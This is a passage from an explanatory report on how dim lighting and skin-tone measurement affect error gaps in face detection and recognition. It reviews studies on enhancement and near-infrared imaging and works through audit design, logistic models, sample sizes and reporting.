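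The first result is surprising if too little light is the main problem for dark skin. But the researchers' score may not have identified the pictures that cause errors, since the error rate stayed high even after they discarded many of the under-exposed ones. The second result is a reason not to simply increase the exposure for every dark-skinned face.

### Brightening the picture afterwards

Low-light enhancement software brightens a picture after it is taken, which can help detectors. In *Enhancement by Your Aesthetic* (2022), it raised a face detector's average precision from 15.6% to 31.3% on 500 images taken in the dark. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs, so part of the benefit may come from making dark pictures look more like those photographs.

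A brighter image isn't always easier for software to use, though. In a test on the same collection of dark images, *DI-Retinex* (2024) found that some methods produced brighter scenes but also more noise and false detail, which made face detection less accurate. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) warns that raising the contrast of a badly exposed face can create random textures that recognition software mistakes for facial features. This risk should be greater for darker faces in dim light, because they reflect less light to the camera.

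The amount of light still limits what the software can recover. *Evaluating Low-Light Image Enhancement Across Multiple Intensity Levels* (2025) compared enhanced pictures with well-lit pictures of the same scenes. At the darkest level, the results of every method shown differed considerably from the well-lit pictures.

The detection results combine people of all skin tones, so they don't show whether enhancement narrowed or widened the gap between them. Tests of related software suggest that results differ by skin tone, but which tones get worse results varies. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks*, Lee (2026) tested a small retouching network on 70 portraits that he had artificially degraded. The network left a green tint in 5 of the 11 portraits with dark skin, 22 of the 32 with medium skin and 25 of the 27 with light skin.

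Light skin fared worst in Lee's test. However, he grouped the portraits by the brightness of the skin in the original photograph, which depends on lighting as well as skin tone, and he had made the portraits too bright rather than too dark. His most useful finding for developers of low-light software is that standard whole-image scores did not reflect the green tint on skin. When he penalised excess green on skin during training, the number of tinted portraits fell from 52 to 1, but the network then gave skin in undamaged photographs a magenta tint.

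The choice of measure can also affect how much error rates differ by skin tone. *COMPOSE* (2024), which presents a tool for editing shadows in portraits, reports larger pixel errors for light skin than for dark skin, but similar scores for both on two measures of visual similarity. A misplaced shadow changes the pixel values of light skin more because light skin contrasts more with shadow.

Software that estimates the lighting in a picture can confuse lighting with skin tone. *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias* (2024) addresses this problem in programs that generate faces under new lighting. If enhancement software made the same error, it could mistake dark skin for poor lighting and lighten it, making the picture a less accurate likeness.

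### Near-infrared light

Near-infrared light has wavelengths just beyond visible red. People can't see it, so a camera can light a face with an infrared lamp without dazzling anyone. Skin types differ widely in how much visible light they reflect, but their reflectance converges above about 900 nanometres, as Scheer, Rohde and colleagues (2024) explain in *Customizable Presentation Attack Detection for Improved Resilience of Biometric Applications*.

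Melanin absorbs less light at longer wavelengths. *Melanin Bias in Cerebral fNIRS*, which simulates optical brain sensors, models this absorption as proportional to the wavelength raised to the power −3.33. By that formula, melanin absorbs about 23% as much light at 850 nanometres as it does at 550 nanometres, which is green light, and about 17% as much at 940 nanometres.

The difference between skin tones doesn't disappear entirely in near-infrared light. Vasudevan and colleagues report that more melanin lowers reflectance there as well as in visible light. Scheer and colleagues report that reflectance hardly depends on melanin above 1,200 nanometres, but the silicon sensors in ordinary cameras detect little beyond 1,000. Sensors for longer wavelengths cost more and often have low resolution.

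Two studies tested face recognition in near-infrared, but neither measured how much it narrows the accuracy gap between skin tones. For *Using infrared to improve face recognition of individuals with highly pigmented skin* (2023), Muthua, Theart and Booysen photographed 542 dark-skinned people around Cape Town in visible light, infrared light and both together. Including infrared raised accuracy from 97.5% to 99.0%, a difference of only about four of the 289 test images.

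Muthua and colleagues had no lighter-skinned comparison group, so infrared might have helped lighter-skinned people just as much. They also took the pictures outdoors, where even the shade had plenty of light, and recognition worked equally well in sun and shade. They recommend indoor tests to find out whether cameras would need an infrared lamp.

Krishnan, Neas and Rattani (2022) compared facial recognition performance for Black and white subjects in *Is Facial Recognition Biased at Near-Infrared Spectrum As Well?* and concluded that it was equitable. But all three of their models separated same-person from different-person pairs better for white subjects, with a d' (a measure of that separation) about 1 to 2 higher. They attribute this mainly to the cameras, since the pictures of white subjects came from a different dataset and had a much higher resolution. That may be right, but this difference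 between the datasets also makes it impossible to tell whether near-infrared light removed a gap due to skin tone. They also didn't run the models on visible-light pictures of the same people.

Infrared cameras can also make face matching harder. Krishnan and colleagues note that infrared pictures show different features from visible-light ones, including more of the veins and the texture of the iris. A border gate that took infrared pictures would have to match them with ordinary passport photographs, so better face detection might not lead to better recognition.

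## Measuring skin tone when the light changes the measurement

Auditors need to know each person's skin tone to test whether dim light widens the gap in error rates between skin tones. Most audits of existing photographs take skin tone from the photograph itself, where a face can look dark because the skin reflects little light or because little light fell on it. If a face that looks dark because of the lighting is labeled as darker-skinned, auditors will count errors caused by the lighting as errors on darker skin.

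*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) distinguishes true skin tone, which doesn't depend on lighting, camera or image processing, from apparent skin tone, which is how the skin looks in a particular picture. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (Feng, Bolkart and colleagues, 2022) explains that software can't work out true tone from the pixels of a face alone, because the light reaching the camera depends on illumination times reflectance. Skin with a reflectance of 0.1 under 400 lux reflects as much light as skin with a reflectance of 0.4 under 100 lux.

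### How far exposure moves the typology angle

Many researchers compute the individual typology angle (ITA), arctan((L* − 50) / b*), from the average colour of the skin pixels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, groups pictures of skin lesions by the ITA of the healthy skin around each lesion.

Software usually converts the angle to one of six classes. *True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard limits: class I (very light) is above 55 degrees, class II is from 41 to 55, class III from 28 to 41, class IV from 10 to 28, class V from −30 to 10, and class VI (dark) is below −30.

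Suppose a well-exposed photograph shows someone with an L* of 63.5 and a b* of 17.0, the lightest of the group averages given earlier. If half as much light reaches the sensor and the camera doesn't compensate, b* and L* + 16 are both divided by the cube root of 2, which reduces them to 79%. L* falls to 47.1 and b* to 13.5, which moves the person from class III to class V.

| Light reaching the sensor | L* | b* | ITA | Class |
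|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.5 | 17.0 | 38° | III |
| Two thirds | 53.4 | 14.9 | 13° | IV |
| Half | 47.1 | 13.5 | −12° | V |
| A quarter | 34.1 | 10.7 | −56° | VI |

The darkest group average (L* 39.6, b* 14.4) has an angle of −36 degrees. Doubling the light would raise it to 13 degrees, above the lighter face at half exposure (−12 degrees), so their order on the scale would reverse.

A camera that adjusts its exposure to faces can make different skin tones measure the same. In the metering example, the camera brought both faces to 18% of the sensor's maximum. Both would then have an L* of about 49.5 and an angle just below zero, so software would put both in class V.

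The colour of the light also affects the measurement. If a warm lamp raised b* to 30 and the camera didn't correct for it, the lighter face would fall from 38 to 24 degrees and the darker one would rise from −36 to −19 degrees, even with L* unchanged.

Photographs of real people vary at least as much as these examples. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared pictures of 345 volunteers taken by different cameras, some on the same day and others up to five years apart. On average, L* differed by 38 units between a Black volunteer's lightest and darkest pictures, and by 39 units for a white volunteer. The two groups' averages differed by only 13 units. All the pictures were taken in one laboratory with office lighting of 600 lux, so most of this variation probably came from the cameras. Pictures from rooms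 with different lighting could vary more.

### Virtual faces under three kinds of light

Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of lighting on virtual humans, the computer-generated people used in games and films. They took skin colours from 827 studio photographs, applied them to a virtual face and produced 19,848 images under three lighting setups. One imitated the light in the original photograph, and the other two, Frontal and Paramount, were common portrait setups. They defined the ITA error as the difference between the virtual face's ITA and that of the person in the photograph.

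For the two lightest classes, the error was similar under all three setups. For the two darkest, it depended heavily on the lighting:

| Median ITA error, in degrees | Light from the photograph | Paramount | Frontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class V | 4.14 | 31.32 | 39.51 |
| Class VI (darkest) | 11.37 | 46.61 | 53.85 |

Most faces in these two classes ended up in lighter classes. Schneider and colleagues link this to graphics software tuned mainly for light skin.

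The ITA formula may explain part of the pattern. With 50% more light, the ITA of a very light face (L* 72, b* 14) would rise by 8 degrees, from 58 to 65, while the darkest group's average would rise by 28, from −36 to −8. The same change in lighting therefore produces a much larger error for dark skin, even if the software processes every skin tone the same way.

Dimmer light lowers ITA more for lighter skin. Halving the light would lower the very light face's ITA by 38 degrees, moving it from class I to class IV. The average for the darkest group would fall by 27 degrees but stay in class VI, because there is no darker class. An audit that relies on ITA is therefore likely to label some lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned in dim photographs, with few mistakes in the other direction.

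The study provides only indirect evidence about cameras, because the faces were virtual and the reference angles came from photographs instead of a skin meter. The error under the first setup was low partly because that setup imitated the light in the reference picture.

### How wrong labels create or hide a gap

Suppose a detector fails on 4% of bright photographs and 12% of dim ones, regardless of skin tone. An audit has 500 photographs for each combination of lighting and skin tone, so the true failure rate is 8% for both skin-tone groups. But the annotators label 200 of the 500 dim photographs of lighter-skinned people as showing darker skin.

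| Label | Bright photographs | Dim photographs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 500 | 300 | 20 + 36 = 56 | 7.0% |
| Darker skin | 500 | 700 | 20 + 84 = 104 | 8.7% |

The audit reports a gap of 1.7 percentage points that doesn't exist. The gap would disappear if the audit compared only dim photographs, because the failure rate in dim light is 12% under both labels.

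That remedy fails if the annotators mislabel the darkest pictures, as they probably would. Suppose the detector fails on 21% of the 200 mislabelled photographs and 6% of the other 300, so the average is still 12%. The failure rate in dim light is then 6% under the lighter label and 14.6% under the darker one (102 of 700). The audit would show no gap in bright light and a gap of 8.6 points in dim light, even though skin tone has no effect on this detector.

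Wrong labels can also shrink a real gap. Suppose the detector fails on 4% of bright photographs of both groups, but in dim light it fails on 10% of photographs of lighter-skinned people and 20% of those of darker-skinned people. If the annotators again mislabel 200 dim photographs of lighter-skinned people, this time at random, the 700 dim photographs labeled as darker-skinned include 100 failures on darker-skinned people and 20 on lighter-skinned people, a rate of 17.1%. The gap in dim light then appears to be 7.1 points instead of 10, while the overall gap appears to be 5.4 points instead of 5.0.

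Howard and colleagues showed in a simulation that poor measurements can also lead researchers to blame the wrong cause. They generated face-matching scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender but not on race, then used a statistical procedure to choose the factors that best explained the scores. With lightness readings from a skin meter, 97% of the 1,000 resulting models included lightness and 17% included race. With lightness values from photographs taken by different cameras on different days, 29% included lightness and 99.6% included race. Race predicted true lightness better than the photographs did, so the procedure chose race instead.

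### Skin meters, grey backgrounds and self-reports

A skin meter, like the one in the Maryland kiosk test, supplies its own light, so room lighting doesn't affect its readings. The readings still vary a little. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* reports an average colour difference of 3.5 units between a person's left and right temples. The main drawback is that someone has to measure each person, which is impossible for most existing photo collections.

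A camera can measure skin tone nearly as well as a meter if the photographer controls the conditions. Howard and colleagues compared L* values from photographs with meter readings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of values rose and fell exactly together.

| Photographs | Correlation with the skin meter |
|---|---|
| Different cameras and days | 0.45 |
| Same day, adjusted for differences between cameras | 0.78 |
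| One camera, adjusted for the brightness of a grey background | 0.92 |

*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021) describes one way to make the background adjustment. The standard grey background should have a pixel value of 119. If it averages 60 in a photograph, the software multiplies every pixel by 119/60, which raises a cheek pixel from 45 to 89. This assumes that the same light falls on the face and the background. If a lamp lit the background more brightly than the person, the correction would leave the face too dark.

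Researchers can also ask people about their own skin. The answer doesn't change from one photograph to the next, but it can be a poor guide to skin colour. In the study by Howard and colleagues, self-reported Fitzpatrick type, which describes how skin reacts to the sun, explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while self-reported race explained 72%.

People rate their own skin tone better by choosing from a palette, such as the Monk scale, than by using the Fitzpatrick scale. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale*, 1,747 people rated their own skin. The best statistical model, which included measured skin colour and race, explained 57% of the variation in Monk ratings and 30% in Fitzpatrick ratings. But showing the Monk palette on a white background instead of a grey one shifted people's choices by the equivalent of 5 units of lightness (L*). White participants also chose lighter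 tones than Black participants with the same measured lightness, by the equivalent of 9 units.

Errors in self-reported skin tone make comparisons between skin tones less accurate, but they don't depend on the light in a photograph. If the same people appear in bright and dim pictures, the wrong labels are equally common in both. Self-reports are therefore less likely than labels from single photographs to create a gap in error rates that appears only in dim light.

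### What annotators can correct for

People can often tell that a face is in shadow and allow for it when judging skin tone. Schumann and colleagues tested this with photographs of 19 people in good and poor light. Ellis Monk had approved one tone for each person. Annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated the skin tone in each image, with five ratings per image from each country. The median rating was within one tone of the one Monk approved for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance was 0.78 of a tone in both good and poor light.

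This is encouraging, but the average distance doesn't show the direction of the errors. Annotators could rate people slightly too light in good lighting and slightly too dark in poor lighting, and the average would still be 0.78 in both. These annotators were also trained and saw the whole picture, which gave them clues about the lighting. For difficult images, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators instead of the more usual three, with two from each of five regions because ratings differed between regions.

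*Colorimetric skin tone scale* provides a stricter test, because it compares people's ratings with meter readings. In its second experiment, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight other people, each taken by one of three cameras. L* differed by an average of 21.7 units between two of the cameras, but ratings on the Monk scale shifted by the equivalent of only 2.4 units, so the raters had corrected for almost 90% of the difference.

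However, they also rated Black people as darker than white people with the same measured lightness, by the equivalent of 17.6 units. The photographs showed only eight people, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but it was much larger than the effect of the camera. An audit that uses such labels may partly compare racial groups, which would make it harder to tell whether a gap comes from the amount of light the skin reflects.

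In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people in the United States to mark the lightest and darkest tones that could describe the person in each picture. The annotators agreed more when they could see a face than when they saw only a patch of skin. Faces may help people judge the light, but they may also encourage people to guess the person's race and choose a tone to match. The experiment didn't test lighting separately. Using the Monk scale instead of the Fitzpatrick scale made no significant difference to agreement.

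People often disagree about the exact skin tone in a photograph, even in good conditions. In the study by Krishnapriya and colleagues, three people assigned Fitzpatrick types to police photographs, and all three chose the same type for only about a third of the images. Using the grey background to correct the colours improved agreement only slightly.

Few researchers report this uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine explained the labelling process, analysed the labels' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

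### One label for all of a person's photographs

Annotators can avoid much of the problem by looking at several photographs of a person and choosing one label for all of them, so that the label stays the same in bright and dim pictures. The raters for Casual Conversations did this. Annotators for the pedestrian images and FACET usually had only one picture of each person.

*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One annotator gave each person a Monk tone, using example faces in normal and low light for comparison. Two others labelled 1,000 of the same people. Annotators chose the same tone only 39% of the time, but were within one tone of each other 88% of the time.

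Giving each person a single label prevents them from moving from the lighter group to the darker group in dim pictures, as happened in the examples above. But if every photograph of someone is dim, the annotator may still choose too dark a tone.

### Software that estimates true skin tone

Some newer programs try to separate skin colour from lighting. Feng and colleagues built one called TRUST, which estimates the lighting from the whole scene before it estimates the colour of the face. They trained it to find the same lighting for every face in a picture.

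Researchers tested TRUST on computer-generated scenes with 2,163 faces whose true colours were known. An older program, DECA, was off by an average of 9 degrees of ITA for the lightest skin and 84 degrees for the darkest. TRUST was off by 12 and 18 degrees. It was much more accurate than DECA for dark skin, but its overall average error of 14 degrees is still about the width of class II or III, so it could easily put someone in the wrong class.

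Lu tested several methods on *TrueSkin*, a collection of 7,299 images in six skin-tone classes. ITA gave the right class for 25% of the images, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Five general-purpose AI models that can interpret images scored between 40% and 49%. A model that Lu trained on the collection scored 74%.

That result is weaker evidence about real photographs than it seems, because an image generator produced 5,509 of the images. The people in them don't exist, so their "true" skin tone is only the tone that at least four of six annotators chose. Lu also discarded images on which fewer than four agreed, which probably removed some of those with the most difficult lighting.

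Matias and colleagues trained a model on real photographs. For people who weren't in the training data, it predicted the exact Monk tone 43% of the time and was within one tone 87% of the time, about as close as their human annotators were to each other. It was more accurate with the whole picture than with only the skin, probably because the surroundings provide information about the light. Harsh shadows and bad exposure could still change its predictions.

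The researchers also showed that such a test can mislead when photographs of the same people appear in both the training and test sets. With that overlap, an earlier version of the model scored 91% on exact tones, averaged across the ten tones, but it scored 36% on new people. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals instead of judging their skin.

For an audit of lighting, consistency matters as much as accuracy. A model that always rates someone one tone too dark distorts the results less than one that is right in good light and two tones too dark in poor light. Developers could check a model's consistency by comparing its ratings of the same person in good and poor light, using the photographs of 19 people that Schumann and colleagues released. Matias and colleagues tested their model on this collection, and it was within one tone for 86% of the images, but that figure combines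 good and poor light.

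## Designing an audit that separates lighting from skin tone

A skin meter gives auditors reliable skin-tone labels, but people with different skin tones may still appear in different light. To separate the effects of lighting and skin tone, an auditor can photograph the same people at several measured light levels. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every skin tone appears in every kind of light. Detecting a moderate change in the error-rate gap takes thousands of volunteers, and the Maryland kiosk test had 624.

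### How pooled results mislead

Suppose a face detector fails on 4% of people in bright light and 12% in dim light, whatever their skin tone. An auditor tests it on a collection in which 30% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people are dim, compared with 60% of those of darker-skinned people. The overall failure rates are:

lighter skin: 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 12% = 6.4%

darker skin: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.8%

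The auditor finds a gap of 2.4 percentage points, although the detector does equally well on both groups in the same light. More pictures from the same source would make the auditor more confident in this gap without correcting it.

Pooling can also hide a gap. Suppose the failure rates are 2% for lighter skin and 4% for darker skin in bright light, and 10% and 15% in dim light. If 60% of the lighter-skinned people and 30% of the darker-skinned people are in dim light, the overall rates are 6.8% and 7.3%. The overall gap is 0.5 percentage points, although it is 2 points in bright light and 5 in dim light.

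In a crossed design, both groups spend the same share of the test in dim light, so neither distortion can occur. The auditor still has to report error rates separately for each kind of light, because an overall rate can't show whether the gap between the groups changes with the lighting.

### One room and four light levels

An auditor testing the face detection in an exam program could seat volunteers one at a time in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from a laptop and in front of a plain grey wall. Lamps beside the camera would light their faces at 320, 80, 20 and then 5 lux, each level a quarter of the one before. The auditor would hold a light meter next to each volunteer's face, pointed at the camera, because a reading taken at the desk could be quite different.

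An auditor who tests only one bright and one very dim level could miss a gap between skin tones that appears only at intermediate levels, as the Kinect test with two players may have done. The lamps also need to stay the same colour as they dim, unlike the lighting in Imatest's camera tests.

The camera's automatic exposure should stay on, since students will use it that way. The auditor can save the shutter speed and gain for each picture to see how much the camera compensated for the dim light. Dimming real lamps also captures sensor noise that darkening a photograph on a computer would miss.

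Volunteers may learn where to look and do better on later attempts. If everyone started in bright light, this practice would make dim light seem less harmful than it is. The auditor can avoid this by giving each volunteer the light levels in a random order. In the kiosk test by Cook and colleagues, everyone used kiosk A before kiosk B. Practice should have helped kiosk B, so it is unlikely to explain why that kiosk failed on so many more people.

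The auditor measures skin lightness with a meter on the same day, and recruits enough people at both ends of the range. The international standard for such tests, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (ISO/IEC, 2024), advises against working out someone's group from the picture under test, because a fault in the picture could then affect both the person's group and the result. Its example is a lens that distorts the width of a face, and the same reasoning applies to a dark exposure that makes skin look darker.

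Photographing each person at every light level keeps their age, hair and glasses constant as the light changes, but the lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups may still differ in these features. If more of the darker-skinned volunteers wore glasses, glasses could produce a gap in error rates at every light level, and a wider one in dim light if they cause more errors there. The auditor should therefore recruit groups with similar ages and a similar share of people who wear glasses, or ask everyone to take their glasses off for one round.

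### Counting the people the camera missed

Suppose 1,000 people with lighter skin and 1,000 with darker skin use a face-matching kiosk in dim light. The kiosk gets no usable picture of 20 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. The matcher then rejects 20 of the remaining 980 lighter-skinned people and 18 of the remaining 900 darker-skinned people, which is 2.0% of each. In total, the kiosk fails on 4.0% of people with lighter skin and 11.8% of people with darker skin, but an auditor who received only the usable pictures would find no gap.

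Cook and colleagues avoided this mistake when they compared face detectors. They left out kiosk B's pictures because the people it had failed to photograph more often had darker skin.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a failure when people can try again. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, sets out its certification rules in *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025). Under these rules, a tester counts a false rejection if the system turns away the right person or gets no usable picture on any attempt. But the system may prompt someone to move because "the lighting is too dark" and try again before it gives its decision, so a student who has to find a lamp could still count as a success.

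An audit of lighting should record whether the first attempt succeeded, whether the person eventually got through, and how long it took. Counting only whether a person eventually got through may be reasonable for certifying a phone, but it would hide the problem that Robin Pocornie and Areeb Khan complained about. Volunteers should stay at the assigned light level for all their attempts.

Running the software on the empty room at each light level would also reveal false detections. A detector that draws boxes around almost anything would miss few people but would also mark parts of the wall as faces.

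### Whether to adjust for lighting

A laboratory test can put everyone in the same light, but in actual use the lighting may differ between groups. Suppose the failure rates for lighter- and darker-skinned people are again 2% and 4% in bright light, and 10% and 15% in dim light. Suppose also that 30% of lighter-skinned people and 60% of darker-skinned people use the product in dim light. The gap in overall failure rates then depends on whether the auditor adjusts for the difference in lighting.

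| Share of people in dim light | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in actual use (30% and 60%) | 4.4% | 10.6% | 6.2 points |
| 30% for both groups | 4.4% | 7.3% | 2.9 points |
| 60% for both groups | 6.8% | 10.6% | 3.8 points |

The argument for adjusting for lighting is that the detector's maker doesn't choose its users' rooms. Its engineers need to know how the product performs on different people in the same light. If they blamed the software for all 6.2 points, they would expect too much from retraining it. Adjusting also makes comparisons fairer between products whose users live in different conditions.

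The argument against adjusting error rates for lighting is that a student who can't start an exam is harmed whether the cause is the software or the lighting. If students with darker skin more often live in poorly lit rooms, an adjusted figure leaves out part of the harm to them. Sometimes the organisation using the product also controls the lighting. An airport that puts its kiosks under weak lamps in one terminal can't reasonably ask an auditor to discount the effect of those lamps.

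A developer needs to know the adjusted gap, which shows whether the product would fail the two groups equally often in the same light. The unadjusted gap matters more to a university or regulator deciding whether to allow the product, because it shows how much the failure rates differ in use. Comparing the two gaps also shows what better lighting could achieve. In this example, giving darker-skinned people the same lighting as lighter-skinned people would reduce their failure rate from 10.6% to 7.3%.

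The adjusted gap depends on the mix of lighting used to calculate it. It is 2.9 points with one mix and 3.8 with the other, because the gap is wider in dim light. An auditor who reports an adjusted gap should therefore state the mix used.

The unadjusted gap is only useful if the share of images in each lighting condition matches real use. The shares in Casual Conversations don't, since they partly result from how the researchers selected images. An auditor could instead measure the light at a random sample of kiosks, or ask a random sample of students to hold a light meter up to their faces before an exam.

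An audit should adjust for the light falling on the face, not for the brightness of the face. Darker skin needs more light to look as bright as lighter skin, so comparing equally bright faces would remove much of the effect the auditor is trying to measure.

### A model with an interaction term

With two groups and two light levels, the auditor can calculate everything from four error rates. A logistic model gives the same answer and can also take account of age, glasses and other characteristics. Its simplest form is

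ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × dim + β₂ × dark + β₃ × dim × dark

Here p is the probability of an error, "dim" is 1 in dim light and 0 in bright light, and "dark" is 1 for darker skin and 0 for lighter skin. The last term is the interaction, which applies only to people with darker skin in dim light. Leaving it out would mean assuming that darker skin multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor in both kinds of light, which the audit is supposed to test.

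For error rates of 2%, 4%, 10% and 15%, the model is

log odds = −3.89 + 1.69 × dim + 0.71 × dark − 0.25 × dim × dark

The coefficients give the same odds ratios as before, about 2.04 (e^0.71) in bright light and about 1.59 (e^(0.71 − 0.25)) in dim light. A reader who saw only the coefficient of −0.25 could easily miss that the gap has grown in percentage points, so the auditor should convert the model's results back into error rates.

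With four light levels, the model can have a separate term for each level instead of one for "dim", so the effect of going from 320 to 80 lux can differ from that of going from 20 to 5. Measured skin lightness can replace the two groups, so that people just either side of a cut-off aren't treated as very different.

### Several pictures of one person

An auditor might take ten pictures of each volunteer at each light level. These give a better estimate of how often the software fails on that person, but are less informative than pictures of ten different people. If the software misses someone once because of the shape of their glasses, it will probably miss them again.

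For m pictures per person and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of independent pictures that each person is worth is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten pictures of one person give as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, pictures of different people. So 5,000 pictures of 500 people give only as much information as about 900 pictures of different people. An auditor who treated all 5,000 as independent would report a margin of error less than half as large as it should be. At this correlation, even thousands of pictures of one person would never give more information than one picture each of two people.

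The model can account for having several pictures of each person by including a term that raises or lowers that person's odds of an error in all of them. A simpler method is to resample the volunteers. The auditor draws people at random from the list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original, and includes all of a person's pictures each time that person is drawn. The auditor then recalculates the four error rates and the change in the gap, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval.

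### How many people the audit needs

Sample size depends on what the auditor wants to detect. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. A "cell" is one combination of skin tone and lighting, such as darker skin in dim light. If each cell contains different people, the number needed per cell to detect a change of d in the gap is

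n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] / d²

For error rates of 2%, 4%, 10% and 15%, the sum is 0.0196 + 0.0384 + 0.09 + 0.1275, or 0.2755. The gap widens by 3 percentage points, so d is 0.03, and n is 7.84 × 0.2755 / 0.0009, or about 2,400. The table compares this sample size with those needed for other aims.

| Effect to detect | People per cell |
|---|---|
| Gap of 5 points in dim light alone | about 700 |
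| Gap of 2 points in bright light alone | about 1,100 |
| Gap widening from 2 to 5 points | about 2,400 |
| Odds ratio falling from 2.04 to 1.59 | about 12,000 |

Measuring how much the gap widens takes more people than measuring either gap alone, because the widening is a difference between two differences, and each of the four error rates adds its own uncertainty. Measuring the odds ratio takes five times as many again. Its uncertainty depends mainly on the rarest errors, which are those for lighter-skinned people in bright light, at only 2%.

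An audit can therefore find a significant gap in dim light and no significant gap in bright light without showing that the gap changed, which requires a test of interaction. With 700 people per cell, for example, an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in dim light but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that it is wider than in bright light.

### What photographing the same people saves

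The audit needs 9,600 volunteers if each combination of skin tone and lighting uses different people. Photographing everyone in both bright and dim light halves this to 4,800, even if errors in bright light are uncorrelated with errors in dim light.

In practice, failures in bright and dim light are probably related. Suppose everyone the software misses in bright light is also missed in dim light. Of 1,000 people with lighter skin, it then misses 20 in both lights and 80 only in dim light. If the failures were unrelated, it would miss 98 only in dim light and 18 only in bright light. The average change would be the same, but the result would be noisier because more people would have different outcomes in the two lights. When the failures overlap completely, the audit needs about 1,500 people per group, or 3,000 in total, less than a third of the original number.

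Cook and colleagues benefited from the same effect when they compared their two kiosks. Kiosk B alone failed on 43 people and kiosk A alone on one. The other 580 had the same result at both, so they gave no information about which kiosk was better. They used McNemar's test, which looks only at the people whose results differ:

(|43 − 1| − 1)² / (43 + 1) = 38.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the value for the difference between the kiosks was far higher. An auditor can use the same test to see whether dim light harms each group. To see whether it harms one group more than the other, the auditor has to compare the average change in the two groups.

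Even a study of 3,000 volunteers would be large. With 624 people, split equally between two skin-tone groups and photographed in both lights, an auditor could reliably detect that dim light widens the gap in error rates only if it widens by at least about 7 to 8 points. FIDO certification requires between 25 and 245 test subjects, depending on the level. That may be enough to show that a product works for most people, but it is too few to show that dim light affects two groups equally.

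A small audit is still worthwhile for a product that performs badly. The auditor can make it more sensitive by recruiting people with very light and very dark skin, where any effect of reflectance should be largest. The auditor would then learn less about people with intermediate skin tones.

### What to report

The basic result is a table of four error rates and both measures of the gap, each with an interval. The table for the example would look like this, with 2,400 different people in each cell and 95% intervals in brackets.

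| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Difference, in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 2.0% (1.4 to 2.6) | 4.0% (3.2 to 4.8) | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.0) | 2.04 (1.44 to 2.90) |
| Dim | 10.0% (8.8 to 11.2) | 15.0% (13.6 to 16.4) | 5.0 (3.1 to 6.9) | 1.59 (1.33 to 1.89) |
| Change | +8.0 points (6.7 to 9.3) | +11.0 points (9.4 to 12.6) | +3.0 (0.9 to 5.1) | × 0.78 (0.53 to 1.15) |

The gap has widened in percentage points, though the increase could be anywhere from less than 1 point to 5. The change in the odds ratio is inconclusive because its interval includes 1, which means no change. An auditor who published only one of the last two columns would give a very different impression depending on which one they chose.

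In face matching, the auditor should also use the same threshold for everyone and in every light. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), the ISO/IEC standard recommends one threshold for all groups, and choosing the best threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is. Loosening the threshold for dim pictures would have the same effect. If the product itself changes its threshold in dim light, the auditor should leave that feature on and also report false matches.

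Several studies from 2026 warn against reducing such results to one fairness score. The testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 fairness metrics for face recognition and concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias, according to *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026). Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* adds that the right metric depends on the type of bias.

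*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much fairness metrics conflict, where 0 is perfect agreement. The index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for one face matcher and from 0.99 to 1.05 for another. But Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by demographics. The index may also exaggerate the conflict. In the only group results the paper includes, the four groups rank in the same order on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Applying the paper's formulas to those results still gives an index of about 0.91, apparently because high accuracy is good while a high error rate is bad. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate reduces the index to about 0.02.

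The difference and the odds ratio give conflicting results in the table above, so the general point holds without the index. Measures of overall accuracy can conflict too. In *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), the matcher FaceNet did better than ArcFace on a score that averages over all thresholds, but ArcFace did better at the strict thresholds that security systems use. An auditor should therefore test each product at the threshold its operators will use.

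Ratios need care when errors are rare. A system that fails on 0.01% of one group and 0.1% of another has a ratio of 10, while one that fails on 2% and 4% has a ratio of only 2 but much higher error rates for both groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes how NIST recognised this problem when it asked for comments on its own measures. Publishing the error rates as well lets readers see how common errors are in each group.

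### Whether standards and laws require results by lighting

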